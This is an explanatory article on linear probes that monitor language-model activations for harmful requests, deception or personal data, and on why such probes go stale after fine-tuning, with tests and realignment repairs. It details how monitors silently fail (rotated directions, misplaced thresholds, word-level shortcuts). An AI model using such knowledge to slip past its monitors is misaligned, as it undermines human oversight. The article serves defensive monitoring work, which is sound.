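# Linear probes under continued training: why they lose accuracy and how a linear map repairs them

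## What a linear probe reads and why further training can break it

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a neural network's internal activations. If the network is trained further, an old probe's accuracy can fall to chance even though the property can still be predicted from the activations. A linear map from the new activations back to the old coordinates, fitted without labels, can then restore the probe's accuracy.

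*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found both things in small transformer models, where old probes were near chance within 1,500 further training steps. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found a milder form of the same pattern in two open models of roughly 2 and 7 billion parameters. The problem matters most to people who use probes as monitors. A probe takes much less compute than a second model that checks the first one's output, so developers attach probes to deployed models to flag harmful requests or signs of deception. They then keep adapting the model but leave the probe unchanged.

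### From activation to score

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes one vector of numbers per token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result to them, and the running sum is called the residual stream. An activation is the vector the model computes at a given layer and token position for a given input. In Pythia-160M, a small open model that Dingeto trained further, each activation has 768 numbers.

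The layers compute with matrices of weights, which training adjusts slightly at every step. A checkpoint is the set of weights saved at one point in training. The same sentence produces different activations in two checkpoints, even at the same layer and position.

A linear probe turns an activation x into a single score:

w·x + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in x, and b is a constant offset. Fitting the probe means choosing w and b so that labelled examples score above zero if they have the property and below zero if they don't. Duan used logistic regression to fit such probes to the residual stream at the last token of a prompt, at six depths. The probes covered four properties: whether a request was harmful, whether the situation was high-stakes, whether the text contained personal information, and whether a prompt that sounded unsafe really was. Each probe took at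 most 1,000 labelled examples, and needing so few is part of the appeal of probes.

The product w·x equals the length of w times the component of x along w, so anything in x at right angles to w adds nothing to the score. In a space of 768 dimensions, the score therefore depends on one direction and is unaffected by the other 767. If training moves the property out of that direction, w stays fixed and the score no longer reflects the property.

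The usual measure of a probe's quality is its AUC, the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe can keep a perfect AUC even when all of its scores are on the same side of zero.

A frozen probe is fitted on an earlier checkpoint and applied unchanged to a later one. It becomes stale once its accuracy falls because the model has changed. A fresh probe is fitted from scratch on the later checkpoint, using labels.

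### Why training can move the coordinates

Training lowers a loss, which for a language model measures how badly the model predicts the next token. The loss depends on the model's outputs, and ordinary training has no term that specifies which internal direction should represent harmfulness or anything else. An internal change therefore doesn't raise the loss as long as the later layers compensate for it.

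In a network that consists of two matrices, the second can compensate exactly for an invertible linear change in the hidden vector. Let the input be z, the hidden vector x = Uz and the output y = Vx. If we replace U by MU and V by VM⁻¹, where M is any invertible matrix, the hidden vector becomes Mx, but the output is still VM⁻¹Mx = Vx.

For example, suppose x = (2, 1) and V is the single row (3, 1), so the output is 7. Let M be a quarter turn, which takes (2, 1) to (−1, 2). The compensating row VM⁻¹ is (−1, 3), so the output is still (−1)(−1) + 3·2 = 7. Because VM⁻¹Mx = Vx for every x, no test of the network's outputs could detect the change. But a probe with w = (1, 0) and b = 0 reads only the first coordinate, so its score drops from 2 to −1 and its prediction switches from property present to property absent.

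V adjusts to changes in U because the same loss trains both. That loss doesn't train the probe, so the probe doesn't adjust. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* shows a similar contrast in simulation. While learning continues, the output weights keep realigning to the drifting hidden weights, and the error stays small. When the output weights are frozen and the hidden weights drift at random without a learning signal, performance degrades markedly. A frozen probe is much like those frozen output weights.

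A real transformer's internal representations can change in fewer ways without affecting its outputs than the two-matrix network's can, because nonlinear operations sit between its matrices and a general M does not pass through them intact. Many such changes are still possible in the residual stream, since layers read from it and write to it through matrices. If the model normalises the stream only by dividing each vector by its length, rotating the entire stream and every matrix that touches it to match leaves the outputs exactly the same. A stretch changes the lengths, so it does not cancel exactly. Drift can still occur without exact cancellation, because the later layers keep training and can adjust to a change that cancels only approximately.

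Duan found that quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower numerical precision, barely affected frozen probes, while fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples) often made them stale. Duan's explanation is that quantization aims to preserve the model's input–output function and fine-tuning does not. That can't be the whole reason, since the two-matrix example preserves the function exactly and still breaks the probe. Another likely reason is that quantization keeps each weight close to its old value, which limits how far the internal coordinates can move.

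### Four kinds of change

Suppose the new activation is Mx + c, where x is the old one, M is a matrix and c a constant vector. (This is an affine map. Nothing guarantees that one M and one c describe the change for every input, and whether they come close is a matter for experiment.) The frozen probe then computes

w·(Mx + c) + b = (Mᵀw)·x + (b + w·c).

So the old probe applied to the new activations gives the same output as a probe with weights Mᵀw and a different offset applied to the old activations. How the old probe fails depends on M and c.

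**Shift of the mean.** If M has no effect and the only change is c, every score moves by the same amount, w·c. The ranking and the AUC are unchanged, but the decision threshold is now in the wrong place, so a monitor may flag everything or nothing. Correcting the offset is enough to repair it.

**Rotation** preserves the activations' lengths and the angles between them, but it leaves the property at an angle θ to w, which shrinks the separation between the classes along w by a factor of cos θ. Suppose two classes have means two standard deviations apart along w, and the remaining variation is equally strong in every direction. The AUC falls from 0.92 with no rotation to 0.89 at 30 degrees, 0.76 at 60 and 0.50 at 90, so small rotations do little harm. Past 90 degrees the ranking inverts, but a random rotation of a high-dimensional space usually leaves the property close to 90 degrees from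 w, because two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in magnitude. This is one reason to expect a badly stale probe to perform near chance.

**Stretching or shearing.** Here M changes lengths and angles. A stretch along w alone doesn't change the ranking, but fitted probes often use one direction to cancel unwanted variation in another. Suppose the first coordinate is s + n, the property plus some nuisance, and the second is n alone. The probe w = (1, −1) recovers s. If training triples the second coordinate, the same probe computes s − 2n, so the nuisance affects the score again. A new probe fitted after training would have weights (1, −⅓) and recover s exactly. No rotation can undo this change, because rotations preserve lengths. A shear does similar damage by adding a multiple of one coordinate to another, so that sentence length, for example, starts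 to affect a score that didn't depend on it before.

**When training removes a direction**, M has no inverse, and activations that used to differ in the property no longer do. Dingeto produced a case by training a model to bring its activations closer to their reconstructions from a text description. Newly fitted probes lost accuracy too. Perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, did not change, so here too the loss didn't show in the model's ordinary performance.

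When further training shifts, rotates, or invertibly stretches or shears a model's activations, a new linear probe can still read the property. This kind of change is called representation drift. If new probes of the same kind also fail, the change is information loss. Only drift allows realignment, which maps the new activations back into the old checkpoint's coordinates so that the frozen probe works again.

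### What pushes the weights around

Drift can happen because equally good solutions exist, but that doesn't explain why the weights move among them. One candidate is the noise in training. Stochastic gradient descent, the basic training method, estimates the best direction for each step from a small sample of the data, so the estimate is never quite right.

Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, worked out the consequences for the two-matrix network. Their network learns to copy its input, one example at a time, through a hidden layer at least as wide as the input. They add a penalty on the squared size of the weights, so the loss is unchanged only when M is a rotation, rather than for any invertible M. When noise pushes the weights away from the set of best solutions, training pulls them back, so those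 deviations fluctuate around zero. Nothing pulls the weights back when they move along the set, so they follow a random walk there, and the hidden vectors rotate together as a rigid body.

The size of each sideways step depends on how far noise has already pushed the weights off the set. The paper's equations imply that the variance of the drift added per step grows with the cube of the learning rate, so halving the learning rate should cut it about eightfold. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov also found that the representations of more frequent inputs drift more slowly. If the same holds for language models, probes for rare content would lose accuracy sooner, but this is an extrapolation from a very simple network.

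Drift can have a direction. Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak (2024), in *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*, trained a network with one hidden layer to predict what an agent in a simulated corridor would see next. They added noise to the updates and kept training long after the loss had levelled off. Training went through three overlapping phases: fast learning, a much slower directed drift in which fewer and fewer hidden units stayed active, and finally undirected drift.

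Their explanation of the directed phase relies on a toy loss with two weights, L = (pq)². The loss is zero wherever q = 0, whatever p is, so the solutions form the floor of a valley. The curvature across the valley is 2p², so the walls are steeper at large p. If noise moves the weights a little way up the wall, to q = δ, the next gradient step has two parts. The large part, proportional to −2p²δ, leads back down to the floor, and the small part, proportional to −2pδ², reduces p. As this repeats many times, the small part moves the weights towards the flat end of the valley.

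In Ratzon and colleagues' experiments without added noise, networks trained by plain gradient descent stopped changing once they had converged, but networks trained with Adam or RMSprop, which scale each weight's step by a running average of its squared gradients, kept drifting. Dingeto's further training of Pythia-160M used AdamW, a close relative of Adam, so one should not expect a language model to stop changing just because its loss has. The drift also depends on the kind of randomness in training. Aitken, Garrett and colleagues (2022) compared several kinds in *The geometry of representational drift in natural and artificial neural networks* and found that randomly switching off units during training gave the closest match to drift in the visual cortex of mice.

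These results come from theory and simulations of small networks that have already solved their task. A language model's loss is usually still falling during continued training, often on new data, so its gradient has a steady component as well as noise. Nobody has yet traced a language-model probe's loss of accuracy to one of these mechanisms. Duan's study measures where probes fail but, as its limitations section makes clear, does not identify which internal directions move.

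### Where in the network the change happens

If further training barely changed some layers, one could put the probe there. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) provides the broadest measurements of how much layers change, from 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Billa recorded activations for the same 290 inputs before and after each run, at seven depths. For the main measure, Billa centred both sets of activations, scaled them to the same overall size, found the Procrustes rotation (the rotation, possibly with a reflection, that brings one set closest to the other) and recorded the remaining mismatch.

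Under standard training, the mismatch grew towards the output in 189 of 190 runs, though how sharply it grew varied widely. By a second similarity measure, the final layer accounted for 41% of the total change across the seven depths in BERT-base, 47% in Pythia-160M and 98% in GPT-2 medium.

Later layers sit closer to the loss and tend to receive larger updates, which might be all there is to it. Billa tested this with an optimizer control. After every step, the control rescaled each layer's update so that its size relative to the layer's weights was the same throughout the network, and left its direction alone. If update size explained everything, the slope of change over depth should vanish. For ordinary next-token training in four small models the slopes were:

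| Model | Slope, standard training | Slope, equalised updates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| OPT-125M | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| CodeGen-350M | 0.272 | 0.160 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.131 | 0.000 |

The slope survived in GPT-2 and OPT, shrank in CodeGen and disappeared in Pythia. However, the larger Pythia-1.4B had a slope of 0.265 under the same control, while OPT-1.3B had only 0.099. Layer arrangement alone therefore does not explain the differences, even though GPT-2 and OPT run the two halves of each layer one after the other and CodeGen and Pythia run them side by side. Update size accounts for part of the slope, and how much depends on the model, its scale and the training objective. The objective also matters under standard training. In eight of nine models, the slope tended to be steeper the further the new objective was from the original one, as measured by the gradients each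 produced before fine-tuning.

Billa's procedure removes the mean and the best rotation before measuring, so its figures leave out two of the four kinds of change. An early layer could rotate by 90 degrees, breaking every probe on it, and still register as unchanged. Duan tests probes directly and finds a different pattern across layers. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, degraded probes at most depths. With QLoRA, which does the same on top of a quantized model, the damage was worst around the middle layers. The two studies differ in models, objectives and token positions, which could also explain the different patterns. A probe on an early layer still needs testing, even if Billa reports little change there.

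### The precedent in neuroscience

The term "representational drift" comes from neuroscience, where it means a gradual change in neural activity while behaviour stays the same. In the olfactory cortex, the pattern of activity for a given smell changes over days although the animal still identifies the smell. Brain–computer interfaces, which translate recorded neural activity into cursor movement, have a similar problem. *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces* describes how a decoder fitted to one period gets steadily worse as electrodes move, devices degrade and neurons change. In *Stabilization of a brain-computer interface via the alignment of low-dimensional spaces*, Degenhart, Bishop and colleagues (2020) kept the decoder and realigned the signal, using the fact that the activity of many neurons follows a small number of shared patterns.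 *Using adversarial networks to extend brain computer interface decoding accuracy over time* classes the method as a Procrustes alignment. In tests with monkeys, the method recovered good cursor control across several days without information about where the animal meant to move, and it sometimes did better than recalibration that used this information. The cause is partly different in these interfaces, since the electrodes may be recording from different neurons over time. Drift is easier to correct in a language model, because its owner can run identical inputs through both checkpoints and compare the activations one by one.

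## Testing an old probe on the new checkpoint

To test whether a probe has gone stale, researchers can run it unchanged on the new checkpoint, using inputs that were not used to fit it, and compare its accuracy there with its accuracy on the old checkpoint. Published results range from near-total failure to no measurable loss. Dingeto's old probes performed near chance after 1,500 further training steps. Duan's probes lost at least 0.05 AUC in 45% of tests after fine-tuning. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found almost no loss, although training had rotated the relevant direction by up to 35 degrees.

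These results can all be right, because how much accuracy a probe loses from a given rotation depends on how well it separated the classes to begin with and how much unrelated variation the rotation adds to its score.

### Running the test

Freezing a probe means keeping every number that turns an activation into a score. Code that fits probes usually standardises the activations first, by subtracting a mean m from each coordinate and dividing by a standard deviation s, both taken from the training examples. The score is then w·((x − m)/s) + b, so m and s are part of the probe too. Recomputing them on the new checkpoint removes any shift of the mean, and any stretch along single coordinates, before the test. That may be a decent repair, but the test would measure the repaired probe instead of the deployed one. Tsatsos kept the base model's standardisation for this reason.

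The tester feeds both checkpoints the same held-out texts and reads activations at the same layer and token position. The chat template (the fixed markers placed around a user's message for many models) must also stay the same, because it adds tokens and can change which token comes last. Duan read activations at the last token of a chat-formatted prompt in both versions of each model. Tsatsos compared base models with chat models and used raw text for both, so that every model in a family received identical tokens.

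Numerical settings can also change a probe's accuracy. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) kept the models' weights fixed and varied only the precision and batch size used to compute the activations. A repeat run at the same settings reproduced every accuracy exactly, so any difference between settings came from the settings. A team that upgrades its serving software along with the model should first rerun the old checkpoint on the new software. Otherwise it can't tell which change affected the probe.

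Old labels remain valid if they describe the input, such as whether a request is harmful, but labels that describe the model's behaviour may be wrong for the new checkpoint. It might answer truthfully where the old one lied, and someone must then relabel the answers.

AUC is the usual first measure, but it covers all thresholds, while a monitor that screens millions of harmless requests needs a threshold with a very low false-positive rate (the share of negative examples it flags). Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is therefore more practical. It is the share of positives the monitor flags when the threshold is set to flag, say, 1% of negatives. In Duan's tests, the median AUC of the harmfulness probes fell by only 0.024, but their median recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 10 percentage points. For the high-stakes probes, median AUC fell by 0.014 and median recall by nearly 12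 points.

The recall figures at a 1% false positive rate are noisy. Duan used at most 500 examples per class and held out 30% of them, which leaves about 150 negatives, so one or two prompts determine the threshold. At a 5% rate, seven or eight prompts determine it, and the median recall losses were 8.7 points for harmfulness and 6.9 for high-stakes. Measuring recall reliably at 1% or below takes thousands of negatives, which are usually easy to collect because ordinary traffic is mostly harmless.

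Like AUC, recall at a fixed false-positive rate doesn't change when all scores shift together, because the tester chooses a new threshold for each checkpoint. A deployed monitor keeps its old threshold, so it helps to count how many negatives that threshold now flags. In Tsatsos's results, the probes at their default threshold flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sound harmful on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. The AUC for telling these prompts from toxic ones changed by no more than 0.042 in either direction, so a tester who looked only at AUC would have passed all four probes.

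### Near chance after 1,500 steps

Dingeto reports the most severe decay and gives the fewest details. In all three seeds (training runs that start from different random weights), the old probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps. Probes fitted on a model from one seed also failed completely on models from other seeds, in all six pairings. The cross-seed failure is expected, since separately initialised models need not use the same coordinates. The failure within a single run is more worrying for anyone who maintains a monitor.

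Dingeto describes this test in a few sentences of the main text and a short appendix, without naming the model. Dingeto trained two kinds of model. One was a small transformer with 8 layers and 256 numbers per activation, trained from scratch on 120,000 stories generated from a template. The other was Pythia-160M. The test's three seeds and six ordered pairs would fit the story models, but Dingeto also trained some versions of Pythia with three seeds.

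The difference changes what "1,500 steps" means. For Pythia, at the batch size Dingeto gives, 1,500 steps would be about 98 million tokens of extra training on a model that had already finished pretraining. The synthetic runs whose length Dingeto states lasted 3,000 steps, so 1,500 steps would be half of a model's entire training, and a large change in its coordinates would be much less surprising.

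The paper also leaves unclear what decayed. The main text refers to probes, but the appendix refers to "readers", a word Dingeto elsewhere uses for the language model that turns activations into text. The paper gives no accuracy values from before or after the decay. "Near chance" cannot be converted into an AUC, because chance in the story models depends on the question, from 1 in 20 for a character's name to 1 in 8 for an activity. The paper has a table of probe scores at successive snapshots of Pythia, but Dingeto refitted those probes at every snapshot. The experiment is good evidence that a probe can fail completely while the model is still training, but it gives little idea of how often or how soon to expect this in a large model.

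### Duan's grid of updates

Duan tested many more combinations and published the numbers. The tests covered two models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with four monitors, twelve updates, six layers and five probes per setting, each fitted on a different 85% of the training examples. That makes 2,880 combinations. Duan ran 2,520 of them, because three kinds of quantized checkpoint were not publicly available for Gemma. Five of the updates were forms of quantization. Three were LoRA adapters, one trained on general instructions, one on refusing unsafe requests and one on removing personal information from text. Three more were the same adapters merged into the model's weights, and the last was a QLoRA adapter for safety.

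Duan set two criteria before the full run. A drop in AUC of at least 0.05 counted as big, and a final AUC below 0.70 counted as a failure in operation. Only probes that started with an AUC of at least 0.75 were eligible.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Lost 0.05 or more | Ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, all kinds | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
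| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

The contrast doesn't depend on setting the cutoff at 0.05. With any cutoff between 0.03 and 0.07, fewer than 7% of the quantization cells count as big drops, compared with more than 35% of the cells in each LoRA family.

The LoRA and merged LoRA rows are nearly the same measurement. Merging an adapter changes how the computer applies the update, not the update itself, and the sets of failing cells overlapped by 98%. This rules out the serving method as the cause but adds no independent evidence about fine-tuning. The five probes in each setting also share most of their training data and read the same updated model. The 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from only four distinct adapters on each of two models, so the uncertainty about the 43% is much greater than the cell count suggests. Duan trained the safety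 adapter with three different seeds, and the median change in AUC varied by at most 0.024, so one unlucky training run probably doesn't explain the result.

The differences between monitors were just as large. Privacy probes had a big drop in 57% of their cells, harmfulness probes in 36%, high-stakes probes in 21% and refusal probes in 8%. These rates include the quantization cells, which make up a third of the grid but only 16 of the 768 big drops. For fine-tuning alone, the rate must therefore be between 82% and 86% for privacy probes and between 8% and 12% for refusal probes. A probe that monitors personal information will usually go stale when its model is fine-tuned.

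The refusal probe still worked even though the safety adapters retrained the model's behaviour on the kind of prompts the probe classifies. The probe predicts whether a prompt is actually unsafe or only sounds unsafe, and a model can learn to respond differently to unsafe prompts without changing how it represents them.

### Large turns with little loss

Tsatsos worked with four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each had two successors, the developer's own instruction-tuned chat model and a distilled model that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning the base on 800,000 examples prepared with its stronger reasoning model, R1. Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words, such as a question about killing a Python process and one about killing a person. Tsatsos sorted the prompts into eight groups by type, then trained on seven and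 tested on the eighth, in rotation, so that each probe was tested on a type of prompt absent from its training data.

The study also measured how far the safety direction had turned. The safety direction points from the mean activation of safe prompts to the mean activation of unsafe ones.

| Base model | AUC on base | Turn, distilled | AUC change, distilled | Turn, instruction-tuned | AUC change, instruction-tuned |
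|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 34.9° | −0.003 | 33.6° | −0.006 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 35.1° | −0.011 | 24.2° | +0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 31.2° | +0.003 | 17.4° | +0.027 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 30.5° | +0.010 | 17.1° | +0.006 |

By Duan's criterion, none of the eight comparisons shows a big drop. However, the 95% interval for the distilled Math-7B extends to a loss of 0.045, and Tsatsos warns that the intervals are too narrow because the eight rounds share most of their training prompts. A second test supports the result, with changes from −0.015 to +0.053 on 1,974 prompts from OR-Bench, which was not used to train the probes.

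Some of the probes even improved, because the successors separate safe from unsafe prompts better than the base models do. This improvement can offset the damage from drift and leave an old probe's AUC unchanged. On the distilled Llama model, the old probe scored 0.897, about the same as before, while a fresh probe reached 0.930.

Distillation moved the whole space, including the safety direction. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt began with "How", and they turned by comparable amounts.

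### What a turn does to the AUC

A short calculation shows why a turn of 35 degrees can be harmless in one case and costly in another. Suppose the probe's scores for positive and negative examples follow two bell curves of equal width, and let d be the distance between their means, in standard deviations. The difference between a random positive's score and a random negative's has mean d and standard deviation √2, and AUC is the probability that this difference is above zero, so

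AUC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which gives the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below a given value.

Suppose training turns the line between the class means by an angle θ, towards a direction that used to carry no information about the class. If the noise is equally strong in all directions, the separation shrinks to d·cos θ, as in the earlier rotation example. Under the same assumptions, recall at a 1% false-positive rate is Φ(d·cos θ − 2.33), because 1% of the negatives lie more than 2.33 standard deviations above their mean.

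| Turn | AUC, d = 3 | Recall at 1%, d = 3 | AUC, d = 1.5 | Recall at 1%, d = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.983 | 75% | 0.856 | 20% |
| 30° | 0.967 | 61% | 0.821 | 15% |
| 60° | 0.856 | 20% | 0.702 | 6% |
| 80° | 0.644 | 4% | 0.573 | 2% |

A strong probe starts with more separation than it needs for a high AUC, so a moderate turn lowers its AUC less than a weak probe's. A turn of 30 degrees lowers AUC by 0.016 when d = 3 and by 0.035 when d = 1.5. At 80 degrees both probes are close to useless. The table also shows why Duan's recall figures look so much worse than the AUC figures, since the same 30-degree turn lowers the strong probe's recall by 14 points.

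We can turn the formula round and ask how far each of Duan's monitors would have to turn to lose 0.05, given its median AUC on the base models:

| Monitor | AUC on base | Turn that costs 0.05 | Cells that lost 0.05 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.848 | 36° | 57% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | 38° | 36% |
| High-stakes | 0.983 | 45° | 21% |
| Refusal | 0.993 | 50° | 8% |

The order is the same in both columns, so a topic may look fragile partly because its probe is weak. Weak probes can't fully explain the failures, though, because privacy and harmfulness differ by only two degrees here, yet privacy probes failed far more often. Duan offers two further reasons. Two of the seven fine-tuning updates retrained the model on text with personal information, and the privacy feature (whether otherwise similar text contains concrete personal details) may lie in directions along which activations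 vary little.

The second reason makes sense once we drop the assumption of equal noise. Let the noise along the probe's direction have standard deviation 1, and let the direction that turns into it have standard deviation τ. If the whole cloud of activations turns by θ, the separation becomes

d·cos θ / √(cos²θ + τ²·sin²θ).

With τ = 1 this is d·cos θ again. With τ = 0 the turn doesn't reduce the separation, because signal and noise shrink together. With τ = 3 a turn of 30 degrees halves the separation, and the AUC of a probe with d = 3 falls from 0.983 to 0.856. τ is typically large for a property in a low-variance direction, because the surrounding directions have more noise. So we can't tell from the angle alone whether a probe still works.

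Tsatsos's data allow a rough check of the simple cosine rule. Dividing the old probe's separation on a successor by that of a fresh probe gives the share that the old probe kept. For the distilled models, the cosine rule predicts shares of 0.82 to 0.86, but the measured shares were 0.88 to 0.98, above the prediction in all four families. A turn partly into quieter directions would produce this. With τ = 0.5, a 35-degree turn keeps 0.94. But the intervals around the individual shares are wide, from ±0.11 to ±0.19, and for the instruction-tuned models the shares were above the prediction in two families and below it in the other two. Tsatsos calls the pattern exploratory, so the rule is safer to use as a guide to the size of the effect than as an exact prediction.

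### Why the studies disagree

The most direct comparison between Duan and Tsatsos is on XSTest, because Duan's refusal monitor and Tsatsos's probes used the same prompts. Their results there agree, with Duan's refusal probes losing a median of 0.005 and Tsatsos's probes moving by a similarly small amount on average. Most of Duan's failures came from properties that Tsatsos didn't test, above all personal information. The harmfulness results are harder to reconcile. Duan's harmfulness probes, fitted on prompts from the WildGuardMix dataset, had a big drop in more than a third of their cells, while Tsatsos's lost almost nothing on OR-Bench.

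Token position may explain some of this. Duan read the activations at the last token of a chat-formatted prompt, where the model is about to begin its answer, and fine-tuning aims to change the answer. Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of the raw prompt, which mostly belong to the user's text. *Represented but misread* (2026) gives independent evidence that position matters. Probes that were transferred between base models and their post-trained versions (the same models after the fine-tuning that makes them assistants) worked at positions within the text, but only partly at the final position, where the answer forms. The separation there, averaged over the upper third of the layers, was 2.0 at best, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.92, and was near zero for Gemma 3 4B on newspaper text. A small check by Duan, in 12 cells, also suggests that position matters. Probes that read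 the model's response lost 0.082 of AUC, while those that read the prompt lost 0.030.

Layer choice looks like a weaker explanation. Tsatsos used the training data to choose the best layer, usually in the middle or later part of the network, which could make the transfer look easy, while Duan averaged over six fixed depths, good and bad. But Tsatsos also tested every layer with a simpler classifier, the safety direction itself, and the largest loss at any layer was 0.030.

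Across these studies, the amount of training is a poor predictor of how much accuracy a probe loses. Distillation on 800,000 examples is a heavier intervention than a rank-16 LoRA adapter, which can change each weight matrix along only 16 directions, yet the adapters did more harm to probes. The number of training steps is also a poor measure of how much a model has changed. Tsatsos also tested checkpoints that other researchers had trained from the same kinds of base model by reinforcement learning alone. On each prompt, the activations of these checkpoints had a cosine of at least 0.9998 with the base model's, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models, and the old probe's AUC changed by at most 0.002. Because these models had hardly changed, the result is not evidence that probes keep working after reinforcement learning in general. A tester who finds that an old probe still works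 should check the cosine between old and new activations before concluding that the probe can withstand further training.

Under the cosine rule, a probe falls to chance only if the direction turns by nearly 90 degrees, or by less if it turns toward much noisier directions. Neither Duan nor Tsatsos typically saw a change that large. Dingeto used far smaller models and continued training all of their weights. If these were the synthetic story models, they may also have been early enough in training that their coordinates had not yet settled.

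### Frozen and refitted probes during pretraining

Some developers publish checkpoints from the whole of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Researchers can use these to test whether a model's age affects how well a probe works on other checkpoints. Maruyama and Pace did this with 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, an open model, in an exploratory post on the forum LessWrong. They took the direction from the mean activation of harmless prompts to that of harmful ones at layer 15, froze it, and scored it on all the other checkpoints.

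Directions from steps 1,000 and 10,000 worked throughout pretraining but got much worse on the post-trained models. Directions from about step 80,000 (mid-pretraining) onwards worked on both later pretraining checkpoints and the post-trained models. Directions from the post-trained models also worked on checkpoints back to about the same stage. This suggests that the layout of the space settles at some point, and that probes fitted before then are at risk of losing accuracy.

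However, the test was easy, because the harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets. A direction fitted on the untrained model already scored about 0.9 on that model, which had learned no language, so the direction can only have been picking up on particular words. When Maruyama and Pace rewrote the test prompts with different vocabulary, the early scores fell to between 0.6 and 0.8, but they ran the cross-checkpoint comparison on the original prompts. Some of the apparent stability may therefore come from the words, which are the same for every checkpoint.

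Tsatsos's study is open to the same doubt, though less so. A classifier that saw only the text reached an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest, while the probes reached 0.878 to 0.931 on the base models. On OR-Bench the text-only classifier reached 0.640, and the weakest probe was only 0.03 better. A test for staleness should use prompts on which a text-only classifier does badly. Otherwise a probe can pass by detecting words even as it gets worse at detecting the property itself.

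Even on the same checkpoints, how well an old probe works can depend on its design. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) studies probes that predict a model's performance on benchmark tasks. On OLMo 3, a probe of one design, fitted at step 200,000, still had an AUC of about 0.75 on the last checkpoint. Another design, which used LoRA, dropped from 0.67 to 0.56 on later checkpoints. On Apertus-8B, probes of the first design scored between 0.716 and 0.768 on later checkpoints. Both the task and the LoRA design differ from those of the linear monitors discussed here, so the numbers don't apply to them, but they do show that a frozen probe can keep working through most of a pretraining run.

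Most research on pretraining checkpoints fits a new probe at each one. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) did this at 37 early checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, using probes that tell morally loaded sentences from neutral ones. Average accuracy reached about 0.95 by step 4,000 and stayed there until step 36,000. Some linear probe therefore worked at every checkpoint, but these results don't show whether any one probe would have worked at all of them, though they are easy to mistake for evidence that one would.

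The same study contains a hint that the thresholds of frozen probes would have been misplaced. Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the activations and recorded how much it took to break each probe. Between steps 4,000 and 36,000, the tolerated noise fell from 18.3 to 4.7. Relative to the size of the activations it hardly changed, from 13.8 to 15.0, so the activations must have shrunk. If every activation shrinks by the same factor, the part of a frozen probe's score that depends on the input shrinks too, but the offset b stays the same. The probe then still ranks inputs in the same order, but its threshold is in the wrong place.

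Comparing the weights of refitted probes, and not just their accuracy, can also show drift directly. *Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues, 2023) fitted probes for nine language tasks, such as labelling parts of speech, at 58 points in the training of five BERT models with different random seeds. On several tasks, accuracy levelled off early while the probes' directions kept changing. Probes from models that started with the same weights but trained on slightly different data ended up around 60 degrees apart, which is within the range seen during a single training run. For models with different seeds, the angles were above 80 degrees. Two probes fitted to the same model can also differ, so part of each angle comes from the fitting and not the model. If a 60-degree turn came entirely from the model, the AUC of a frozen probe would fall from 0.983 to 0.856 under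 the cosine rule, while a refitted probe might show no loss.

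## Telling moved information from lost information

Whether a stale probe can be repaired depends on whether training moved or destroyed the information it reads. One can tell by fitting a fresh probe on the new checkpoint and scoring both probes on the same held-out examples. If only the stale probe fails, the information has moved. If both fail, the information is no longer linearly decodable at that layer.

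### Running the fresh-probe test

The new probe should be fitted with the same labelled examples, train/test split, layer, token position and regularisation (a penalty on large weights that limits overfitting) as the old one, so that only the activations differ. If the old labels are still valid, the test needs no new labelling, just one more pass of the examples through the new model.

| Frozen probe | Fresh probe | Likely meaning | Action |
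|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Training barely affected what the probe reads | Keep the probe and check its threshold |
| Fails | Works | The information moved | Realign the activations, or deploy the fresh probe |
| Fails | Fails | No linear access at this layer | Try other layers or a nonlinear probe; realignment won't help |
| Works | Fails | The fresh fit went wrong | Check labels, sample size and regularisation |

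Realignment can't help in the third case because a frozen probe behind an affine map is itself a linear probe, with different weights and a different offset. If no linear probe separates the classes on the new checkpoint, no affine map will let the old probe separate them. But a fresh probe fitted on few labels can miss the best direction, so a small shortfall in its accuracy is only weak evidence that linear probes can no longer separate the classes.

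Duan ran the test in 42 cells and calculated the recovery fraction, here the share of the lost AUC that the fresh probe regains: (fresh − frozen) / (original − frozen). The median was 0.981. At that fraction, if a probe's AUC had fallen from 0.95 to 0.85, a fresh probe would reach about 0.948. So in the typical cell, fine-tuning had moved the information and destroyed almost none of it.

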